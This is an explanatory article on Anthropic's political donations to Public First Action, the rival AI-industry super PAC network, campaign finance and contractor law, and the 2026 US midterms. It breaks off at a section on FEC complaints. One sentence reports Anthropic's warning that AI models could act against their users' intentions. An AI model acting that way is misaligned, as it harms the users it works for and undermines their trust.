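# Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action and the 2026 US midterm elections

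## The companies, the political groups and the election

On 12 February 2026, the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a US nonprofit that campaigns for safety and transparency rules for AI. Super PACs tied to the nonprofit backed candidates in that year's congressional midterms. A rival network of super PACs, which received money from the president of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, backed candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

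Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February announcement that it did not want "to sit on the sidelines" while others settled AI policy. It gave another $20 million in July and said then that neither donation may be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). That would make both restricted gifts, which are donations whose donor limits what the money may pay for.

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Former OpenAI employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, which Amodei describes as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. On the day of the gift, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that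 Anthropic has pushed for stringent rules. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied hard against state AI safety rules, arguing that they could hamper innovation and set the United States back in its technology race with China. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* described Anthropic as an outlier in its industry.

### The legal and political terms

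Much of the dispute concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium failed in the Senate after members of both parties opposed it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Public First Action opposes such federal efforts (The Guardian, *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation*).

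A super PAC is a political committee that may take contributions of any size from people, companies and unions, provided it gives nothing to federal candidates, either in cash or as advertising planned with their campaigns. This definition comes from *Registering as a Super PAC*, by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. Super PACs date from 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* that January allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on elections, and a related case, *SpeechNow v. FEC*, helped make possible committees that pool such money. One example is Defending Our Values PAC, which in February 2026 was preparing ads for the Republican senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

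These committees spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as spending on advertisements or mailings that expressly urge voters to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate, and that the payer has not worked on with any candidate or party. An ad meets the first condition if it uses a phrase such as "Smith for Congress", or if a reasonable person could take it only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever the sponsor intended. For example, Public First Action's Democratic arm made $450,000 in independent expenditures in February 2026 to support Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Payers must disclose independent expenditures to the FEC, some of them within 24 or 48 hours, so the public record of this spending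 is fairly good.

Issue advertising argues about a policy without expressly urging a vote. The nonprofit Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on ads for federal AI rules in place of differing state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Issue and electoral advertising can be hard to tell apart. On the day of Anthropic's gift, Public First Action announced ads about Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee. Birnbaum reported that the ads would focus on her work on children's online safety. Such an ad praises a candidate during a campaign, and whether it counts as electoral advertising depends on its exact wording.

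Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation named after a paragraph of the US tax code. The IRS allows such a group some political activity as long as this is not its primary activity. The group may also lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to report its donors publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

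Campaigners often pair a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. A super PAC must name its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the filing need not show who funded the nonprofit. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an online tracker of technology money in politics, lists Public First Action among the donors to the group's own super PACs, so outsiders can mostly use the filings to trace that money only as far as the nonprofit. Critics call such money "dark money", and they apply the term to both sides in this dispute.

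### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

The industry's network, Leading the Future, came first. It launched on 25 August 2025, the same day Bloomberg Law published *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Its press release, available in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), announced more than $100 million in initial commitments. The release listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, but not OpenAI itself.

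The political consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans, and Vlasto was an aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. According to the press release, the network's super PACs would make independent expenditures for and against candidates, while its 501(c)(4) groups would develop policy, publish scorecards of legislators and run rapid-response campaigns. The main super PAC, Leading the Future, has two groups under it, Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. Build American AI is the network's nonprofit arm. The network's first ads, in late 2025, concerned congressional races in Texas and New York, and CNN reported that the organisers called them an "opening phase".

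Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. Fairshake builds a fund so large that no politician can ignore it, then rewards allies with friendly ads and punishes a few opponents with attack ads. The ads are seldom about the industry. The blogger danieleth stressed in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that they are about issues such as healthcare or inflation, because their purpose is to give elected politicians a reason to side with the donors whatever voters think about cryptocurrency. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after a multimillion-dollar campaign may decide that voting against the industry is not worth the risk.

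Fairshake's reputation rests largely on the 2024 elections. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. It also opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of cryptocurrency, and he lost his seat. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits it with "a role" in Brown's defeat, and the evidence seems to support little more than that, since Trump carried Ohio that year by about 11 percentage points. Fairshake claimed much more credit, which benefited it whether or not the claim was true.

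The 2026 results damaged that reputation. Fairshake's spokesman pointed to a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost, and Brown returned to the Senate. White concludes that Fairshake's influence over Congress, which depends on lawmakers' fear of it, is now much weaker.

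The cryptocurrency industry's money did better in primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Of the $48.5 million that cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. There is good reason to concentrate money in primaries, because turnout is low, many voters have never heard of the candidates, and in a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides who takes the seat. These figures don't show how much of the success was due to the money and how much to skill at picking candidates who were going to win anyway.

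### Public First

Two former members of the House of Representatives, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, organised the response to Leading the Future. In late November 2025 they announced a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party, with a goal of raising $50 million for candidates who support AI safeguards. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quotes their press release, which presented the project as a counterweight to "anti-safeguard super PACs". The project, Public First, copied Leading the Future's pairing of a nonprofit with super PACs and its separate arms for each party. Like Leading the Future, it proposed to spend money both supporting allies and opposing opponents.

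Journalists use "Public First" for several bodies, which causes some confusion. Anthropic's money went to the nonprofit, Public First Action. Three super PACs have ties to it, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026): Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. Citation Needed lists Carson as leader of the Democratic PAC and Stewart as leader of the Republican one. Both men also lead the nonprofit, so the people who decide how to use Anthropic's gift overlap with those who run the super PACs.

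At the time of the launch, danieleth thought a smaller fund could hold off a larger one, for several reasons. Political money has diminishing returns, because the first ads in a primary make an unknown candidate known, while later ones have to change minds, which is harder. Polls showed the public in favour of regulating AI. Politicians find it difficult to choose between rich donors and voters, but the choice becomes easy once the voters' side has rich donors too. Finally, a public fight between two networks would draw attention to AI, and politicians listen more to voters on subjects that voters notice.

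The author openly favours regulation and was writing before either network had spent much. The argument also assumes that people who want AI rules care enough about them for candidates to worry, and polls about regulation cannot support that assumption by themselves.

### What was at stake in November 2026

In midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, voters choose all 435 members of the House and about a third of the Senate. The winners in 2026 stood to write the first national law on AI, and AI companies and executives were spending money on campaigns in the hope of influencing the bills under development, as CNBC (2026) reported in July.

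Both networks said they wanted a federal law. Leading the Future sought a single national standard to replace state rules, which its supporters regard as a patchwork that slows the industry. Public First Action opposed overriding state laws unless Congress first enacted stronger safeguards. It also wanted transparency from frontier developers and export controls on AI chips. The difference matters most if Congress passes a weak law, because overriding state laws could then leave the country with less regulation than before. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, more than either party usually holds, which probably helps explain why each network built one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

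The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributed some of their victories partly to voters' anger over AI data centres. Neither network had been founded to fight over that issue.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | Bloomberg Law |
| 29 October 2025 | News breaks of its nonprofit arm, Build American AI | Axios |
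| Late November 2025 | Carson and Stewart announce Public First | Slashdot |
| December 2025 | Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws | *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic announces its first $20 million gift | Anthropic |
| 19 February 2026 | News breaks of the Public First network's first spending for Bores in New York | Bloomberg Government |
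| 30 June 2026 | Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million | Axios |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic announces its second $20 million gift | Anthropic |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections; Democrats win control of Congress | Chow |

Four questions about the donation need evidence. The first is on what terms Anthropic gave the money, and whether Public First Action could keep it separate from its super PACs' electoral work. The second is where the two networks' money went, and the third is whether any of it changed who won or what legislators did. The fourth is whose interest the gift served. Anthropic says the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny on companies like itself, while Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect the same policies would benefit its business.

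## What Anthropic said the money was for

Anthropic explained its donations in two short posts on its website, in February and July 2026. In July it asked for stricter regulation than in February. It mentioned the bar on using the money for elections only in the July post. Most early news coverage had described the first donation as money for candidates.

### The February announcement

Anthropic began with the dangers of AI, writing that people were already using it to automate cyberattacks and might later use it to help make weapons, and that the models themselves could act against their users' intentions. As evidence of how quickly AI was improving, the company said it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive models kept beating it. Anthropic argued that policy choices made in the next few years would therefore affect nearly every part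 of public life, and that the United States had no federal framework in prospect.

Anthropic wrote that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards, that few groups were organising in favour of them, and that Public First Action was working to fill the gap. It also cited recent polling in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but did not name the pollster in the text.

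Anthropic then listed four policies, and wrote that Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared them:

- Companies that build the most powerful models should show the public more of how they manage the risks. Anthropic would exempt smaller developers.
- Congress should pass a robust federal framework for AI, and should not override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
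- The government should control exports of AI chips, so that the United States stays ahead of authoritarian rivals.
- New regulation should concentrate on the most immediate serious risks, which Anthropic identified as biological weapons and cyberattacks that use AI.

The list gives few details. Anthropic did not say what the safeguards would have to be stronger than, though it presumably meant the state laws that Congress would override. It also did not say what a rule on biological weapons would require of a developer. Nothing on the list would clearly let a regulator stop a company from releasing a model.

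### What Anthropic asked for in July

Five months later Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". Its main example was its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had released it only to a limited group of cyber defenders so they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. Anthropic argued that a model like this could threaten hospitals and the energy grid if malicious people got hold of it.

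The biggest change in the July proposals is what would happen after a company finds that its model is dangerous. Under a transparency rule, the company must publish what it knows, and any consequences depend on how customers, journalists and legislators react. Under the July proposals, outsiders would also evaluate the developer's work, and the government could impose civil penalties or hold back the model.

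| Subject | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of frontier developers | More public information about how they manage risks | Testing for catastrophic risk, published findings, independent evaluation, a robust security programme |
| Powers of government | Targeted regulation of biological and cyber risks, with no powers specified | Power to verify safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block deployment |
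| Competition with China and other rivals | Export controls on AI chips | Tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and curbs on illicit access to models |
| State laws | No preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Support for new state transparency laws; no mention of preemption |

The silence on preemption may mean little, since Anthropic was still praising state laws that a federal override would threaten. A more important difference is who would campaign for the measures. In February Anthropic presented the four policies as ones that it and Public First Action both supported. In July it presented the stricter measures as its own, taken from a document called the Advanced AI Framework, and did not say that Public First Action had adopted them. It described the donation as one way to draw more attention to the debate.

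In October, Anthropic's representatives were promoting a draft bill on Capitol Hill, according to a Politico report summarised in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

### When Anthropic disclosed the restriction

When Anthropic made its case for the donation in February, it described Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) that would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It did not use the words "candidate" or "election". Reporters still took the money to be for campaigns. The headline on Birnbaum's Bloomberg article described Anthropic as pledging $20 million "to candidates". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would "back U.S. political candidates" and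 attributed this plan to Anthropic's own statement. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) also misidentified the recipient, calling it a super PAC.

The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic had complained about well-funded political organisations, and the obvious example, Leading the Future, was founded to spend on elections. On the same day, Public First Action announced ads praising politicians who were running for office. If Anthropic had already barred the use of its donation in elections, it had good reason to correct the coverage, but it did not do so publicly for two months.

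The restriction became public in mid-April, after Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted the donation "from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer reported the exchange in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, where it acknowledged having assumed the opposite. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before. Public First Action's spokesperson would not tell Transformer what share of the group's contributions it could spend on elections.

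The Washington Post reported on 23 May that the donation could not pay for election ads. In July a spokesman for Public First Action told CNBC that the money was for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

Anthropic's wording became broader over time. In April its spokesperson mentioned only federal elections. That would have let Public First Action spend the money on a governor's race, such as Marsha Blackburn's in Tennessee. In the July post Anthropic extended the restriction to any candidate for "federal, state, or local office" and applied it to both donations. The spokesperson may have given a shortened version in April, or the two organisations may have agreed broader terms later. Neither appears to have published a gift agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which.

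Many people missed the correction. On 22 June, NPR (2026) still described Anthropic as backing the super PACs that were spending for Alex Bores in Manhattan. In September, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, counted Anthropic among AI donors who had together given more than $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates". News of the second gift was closer to the company's account. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026) called the recipient a "lobbying organization".

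Transformer argues that the confusion probably helped Public First Action. Politicians and other donors could believe that a fast-growing company was backing the super PACs and would give many millions more, so the group gained some deterrent power without spending Anthropic's money on campaigns. This seems plausible, but Transformer does not identify a donor or politician who acted on the mistaken belief.

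### What Anthropic's executives and staff gave

Anthropic's chief executive and some of its employees gave their own money to the network's super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC, the bipartisan one, on 4 May, according to Citation Needed. The committee's filings made the gift public in mid-July. Five other Anthropic employees had given the same committee a total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

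Public First PAC soon passed on most of this money. It raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Jobs and Democracy was spending millions to elect Bores at the time. The filings therefore connect Anthropic's staff to electoral spending much more directly than they connect the company. Citation Needed counts $3,154,900 from Anthropic staff, including Amodei, which is about 8% of what the company gave Public First Action.

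A few employees had given earlier. Six individuals gave directly to the super PACs by the end of March, including Jan Leike, who then led Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and the researcher Peter Lofgren, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Axios reported in April that the Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, had disclosed gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe.

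Employees also gave directly to candidates' campaigns, which political professionals call "hard money". The law limits these donations to $3,500 per person for each election, but the campaign can spend them as it likes, on staff and rallies as well as ads. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given a little over $300,000. Anthropic employees gave the most to Bores, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, a California legislator running for Congress, who received more than $110,000. Both had led work on state AI safety laws.

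Anthropic told Transformer that its employees donate as private citizens. Their donations were concentrated on Bores and Wiener, but employees who read the same arguments could choose the same candidates without direction from the company. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, and public threads on LessWrong, a forum popular with effective altruists, urged support for particular candidates.

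Other donations look less coordinated. In Michigan, employees gave $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow and $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, rivals for the Democratic Senate nomination, according to figures compiled by Transformer. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, linked the timing to Anthropic's efforts to improve relations with the Trump administration, but the donation records cannot establish Brown's reasons. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported that employees also gave more than $64,000 to state candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering AI safety rules.

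Anthropic also has an employee-funded political committee, AnthroPAC, which registered with the FEC on 3 April 2026. It is a conventional corporate PAC, which may give limited sums directly to candidates, and it planned to support members of both parties. Employees may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A bipartisan board oversees the PAC, and the company puts no money into it, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* explains. By late May, AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 and had not yet picked any candidates, Transformer found. AnthroPAC has far less money than was donated to Public First Action, but it lets Anthropic support candidates under its own name.

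### What a donor's own statement can prove

Anthropic's posts are good evidence of which policies it publicly supported and when, but weaker evidence of the terms it agreed to with Public First Action in February. The company first described those terms when a reporter asked about a possible breach of the law, and a different answer could have caused it serious trouble.

Even so, the restriction probably existed from the start. The contractor question was public before the gift, so Anthropic's lawyers had an obvious reason to put a limit in writing. In late 2025 a reporter pointed out that the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and asked whether the company would donate to Carson's new group. Anthropic did not respond, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*.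 The recipient later confirmed the restriction, although it too had an interest in the donation being lawful.

The published totals are consistent with Anthropic's account but don't confirm it. Axios reported that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which only $20 million came from Anthropic. The other $60 million or so would more than cover the $23.3 million of independent expenditures that Citation Needed attributes to the network, but the totals would be the same if there were no restriction. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the nonprofit's transfers to its super PACs had come from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. Transformer assumed the restriction held when making that calculation, so the result is not evidence that Public First Action obeyed it.

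A rule about how a recipient may spend money also does not establish what the donor hoped to achieve. Lansing quotes a passage from Anthropic's October share prospectus in which the company told investors that it had taken part in political processes, "including through contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations". This is broader than the "public education and policy mission" in the July post but consistent with it, because a company can support a political organisation without paying for its campaign ads. The gift agreement would show what terms the two organisations accepted in February, but checking whether the nonprofit kept to them would require its internal accounts.

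## How the law treats such a gift

Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates for Congress (U.S. Code, *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*). The same section also forbids companies to spend independently on elections, but the Supreme Court struck down that part in *Citizens United*. Independent expenditures then grew from $143.7 million in the 2008 election cycle to nearly $1.4 billion in 2016, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (Srinivasan, 2020).

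A company now has three main ways to put money into national politics. It can give to a super PAC, give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, or set up a committee that its employees fund.

| | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Employee-funded committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on giving | None | None | $5,000 a year from each employee; the company may pay only the running costs |
| Disclosure | Must name anyone who gives more than $200 a year | Generally need not name donors | Must name anyone who gives more than $200 a year |
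| Permitted use | Unlimited independent expenditures, but no gifts to federal candidates | Public education and lobbying without limit; election work if it is not the primary activity | Limited gifts to candidates |
| Open to federal contractors | No | Yes, if the gift is not for federal elections | Yes |

Anthropic has used the second and third routes, through its gifts to Public First Action and through AnthroPAC. Its chief executive and some employees have used the first with their own money.

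### How much a nonprofit may spend on elections

According to Transformer, the primary-activity rule for a 501(c)(4) is usually read to mean that election work must make up less than half of the group's spending, and Public First Action might have to stay well below that. The nonprofit's gifts to its super PACs would presumably count towards the limit, since those committees exist to spend on elections.

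Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad could help Gottheimer win votes, but Transformer pointed out that it does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, because it doesn't tell viewers how to vote.

The effect of Anthropic's restriction also depends on how it defines the ads it forbids. If the gift agreement forbids only ads that openly ask for votes, Public First Action could spend the money on ads praising friendly politicians throughout an election year. A broader definition would rule out many of those ads. Neither organisation has said which definition they agreed on.

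### When a nonprofit must name its donors

A 501(c)(4) that itself buys election ads must report some of its donors to the FEC. For decades, a 1980 FEC rule required a group to name a donor only if that person had given money for the particular ad or mailing the group was reporting. Someone who gave $1 million for election ads in general could stay anonymous.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, challenged this rule in a case about Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) that had made more than $100 million in independent expenditures without naming any contributors. At a fundraiser in Tampa, Crossroads adviser Karl Rove told guests that an unnamed donor would give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, a Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, and wanted others to match it. The matching appeal raised $1.3 million. Crossroads also showed the guests 14 sample ads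 against Democratic candidates and asked for money.

The FEC's lawyers concluded that Crossroads did not have to name any of these donors, because nothing showed that they had given for a specific ad. The commissioners split 3–3 on the recommendation and dismissed the complaint. CREW then sued.

The courts found that the rule required much less disclosure than the law did. The law told groups to name people who contribute to further "an independent expenditure", while the FEC's rule referred to "the reported" one. A separate provision requires any group that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures to name everyone who contributed more than $200. The district court's order striking down the rule took effect in September 2018, according to the FEC's summary of the case, and Srinivasan held in August 2020 that the rule conflicted with both provisions.

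CREW still did not learn who the donors were. The FEC's lawyers again recommended dismissing the complaint, arguing that Crossroads had relied on the old rule, and the commissioners again deadlocked.

The ruling probably makes little difference to Public First Action, which appears to leave independent expenditures to its super PACs. In their filings, the super PACs have to name only the nonprofit, not the nonprofit's own donors. Srinivasan described groups that use this arrangement as "a kind of pass-through".

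Anthropic's gift is also protected by the law's definition of a contribution as money given "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". A gift truly restricted to public education does not fit that definition, so Public First Action would not have to report it even if the group bought election ads itself.

### The ban on contributions by federal contractors

Companies that sell to the federal government face an additional ban under the U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors*. A contractor may not contribute, "directly or indirectly", to any party, political committee or candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The ban begins when contract negotiations start and lasts until the work is finished or the negotiations end, whichever is later. Knowingly asking a contractor for such a contribution is also illegal, so Public First Action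 had its own reason to want a clear restriction.

Under exceptions in the FEC's regulations (eCFR, *Federal Contractors*), contractors may give in state and local elections, their employees may give their own money, and the company may run an employee-funded committee. The FEC states in its guidance that there is no exception for super PACs. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who works on government contracts and political contributions, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that clients often mistake super PACs for a loophole.

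In the main court decision on the ban, *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), three individual contractors argued that it violated their rights to free speech and equal treatment. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the ban because it helps prevent the exchange of contributions for contracts and keeps politics out of the choice of suppliers. But two of the three contractors had finished their contracts by then, so the court considered only the remaining contractor, who wanted to give to candidates and parties. According to the FEC's summary, the court limited its decision to that situation, so *Wagner* did not settle how the ban applies to a company's gift to a nonprofit.

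The ban probably allows a contractor to pay a nonprofit for public education or lobbying, because it applies to contributions, which the law defines as money for influencing federal elections. Read literally, though, the phrase "any political purpose or use" could also cover a campaign for AI legislation. Even under the narrower reading, a contractor could not route money through the nonprofit to a super PAC. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner before Anthropic's gift that earmarking money for that purpose would break the law.

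### Whether the ban explains Anthropic's restriction

Anthropic was probably a federal contractor when it announced the first gift, since it had won its Defense Department contract the previous July. By 6 April the contract had been cancelled, according to *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026), and Anthropic was fighting the department's decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

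It is less clear whether the ban applied to Anthropic's second gift, on 21 July. The Pentagon contract had ended by then, so the ban would have applied only if Anthropic held another federal contract or was negotiating one.

Anthropic has not publicly given the ban as the reason for the restriction, and did not mention the ban in its February or July posts. Transformer came closest to connecting the two, because Anthropic disclosed the restriction in reply to Transformer's question about contractors.

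The restriction's April wording fits this explanation, because it mentioned only federal elections, the same ones the ban covers. But the July version added state and local elections, where federal law allows contractors to give, and Anthropic kept the restriction after it had lost the Pentagon contract. Something besides the ban may have mattered by then, such as a wish not to look partisan. Still, a company that hoped to win federal work again might have preferred a broad rule that left no doubt about its compliance.

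Anthropic's other political giving is also consistent with the ban, since its exceptions cover both employees' personal donations and AnthroPAC. This is weak evidence, because companies without federal contracts often give in the same ways.

A large fine was unlikely. The FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a Democratic-aligned super PAC while bidding for and carrying out Army contracts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. Another contractor, the Hamilton Company, paid $56,000 over a $300,000 gift. Holman said that none of his many complaints about indirect giving had led to enforcement.

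Anthropic still had reason to be careful. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases under campaign finance law even when the FEC cannot act. A proven breach could also have damaged the company's chances of winning contracts. The ban is a good explanation for the February restriction but a weaker one for July's.

### How a restricted gift can free other money

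Even if Public First Action follows the restriction, Anthropic's money could increase its election spending. The nonprofit can use the gift for education it would otherwise have funded from other donations, and spend those donations on elections instead.

Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million in unrestricted donations and then receives $20 million that it may spend only on education. Suppose also that it spends all $80 million and may devote up to half of that to elections. The table shows the most it could move into elections under two starting plans.

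| Starting plan | Education | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly education, before the gift | $45 million | $15 million |
| Mostly education, after the gift | $45 million | $35 million |
| As much election work as allowed, before the gift | $30 million | $30 million |
| As much election work as allowed, after the gift | $40 million | $40 million |

Under the first plan, the restricted gift replaces $20 million of other donors' money in the education budget. The nonprofit can then spend all of that other money on elections and still be under the limit. Under the second plan, the nonprofit has already reached the limit. The gift raises its total budget and therefore its limit, so it can spend $10 million more on elections. In both cases, the donor's own money pays only for education.

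This is a maximum, and several things could keep the nonprofit from reaching it. Other donors might have restricted their gifts too. The gift agreement might require the nonprofit to add the new money to its existing education budget. The nonprofit might also have no use for more election money, or might use the gift to do more education. But any 501(c)(4) that works on elections needs a larger programme of other work to satisfy the tax rule, so a restricted gift can usually replace money that would have gone to that other work.

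The actual figures give less reason to think that this happened in the spring. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, and Axios reported that about $20 million of that had arrived in the previous ten days. Before those ten days, donors other than Anthropic had given roughly $40 million, about four times the amount transferred.

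Public First Action could therefore have made the transfer without Anthropic's gift, unless it had already committed most of the other money. The transfer was also only about a sixth of the roughly $60 million the group had raised from all donors by mid-June, so the tax limit probably did not restrict it. However, the $80 million may include donations made directly to the super PACs. In April the group would not tell Transformer whether an earlier total referred to the nonprofit or to the PACs.

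The best evidence of substitution would be a budget from before the gift, showing how much Public First Action had planned to spend on education without it, but the nonprofit has not published one. Donors' behaviour would matter too, because someone who knew that Anthropic was paying for education could have given directly to a super PAC, where the tax limit does not apply.

### The "dark money" objection

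The Washington Examiner called Carson's network a "dark money" operation in 2025, before Anthropic had given anything. It warned that Anthropic could give to the nonprofit anonymously and that the nonprofit could pass the money to a super PAC, which would get around the contractor ban.

Its example was Koch Industries. Taylor Lincoln, a researcher at Public Citizen, wrote that a Koch subsidiary received more than $50 million in 2011 and 2012 to supply the military with toilet paper, while Koch moved $274 million through nonprofits to influence elections. Two of the nonprofits later paid $190,000 in fines for reporting failures.

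Carson told the Examiner that donors from both parties, inside and outside the industry, wanted to counter the "unmatched election spending" of opponents of safeguards. This explains why he wanted the money, but not why the donors should be anonymous. He and his spokesperson would not promise to refuse money from Anthropic.

Anthropic's own conduct is a better answer to the objection, but only for its own $40 million. It announced both gifts, and if the restriction holds, its money did not reach the super PACs. This does not answer the objection for the nonprofit's other donors. Carson told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he did not name them.

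Leading the Future discloses more about its largest donors because they gave directly to its main super PAC, which had to name them. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, discloses no more about its donors than Public First Action does.

### Complaints to the FEC

The main formal complaint in this dispute concerns the companies that Leading the Future's super PACs pay. The Campaign Legal Center filed it against Think Big and American Mission on 5 May 2026 and summarized it in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

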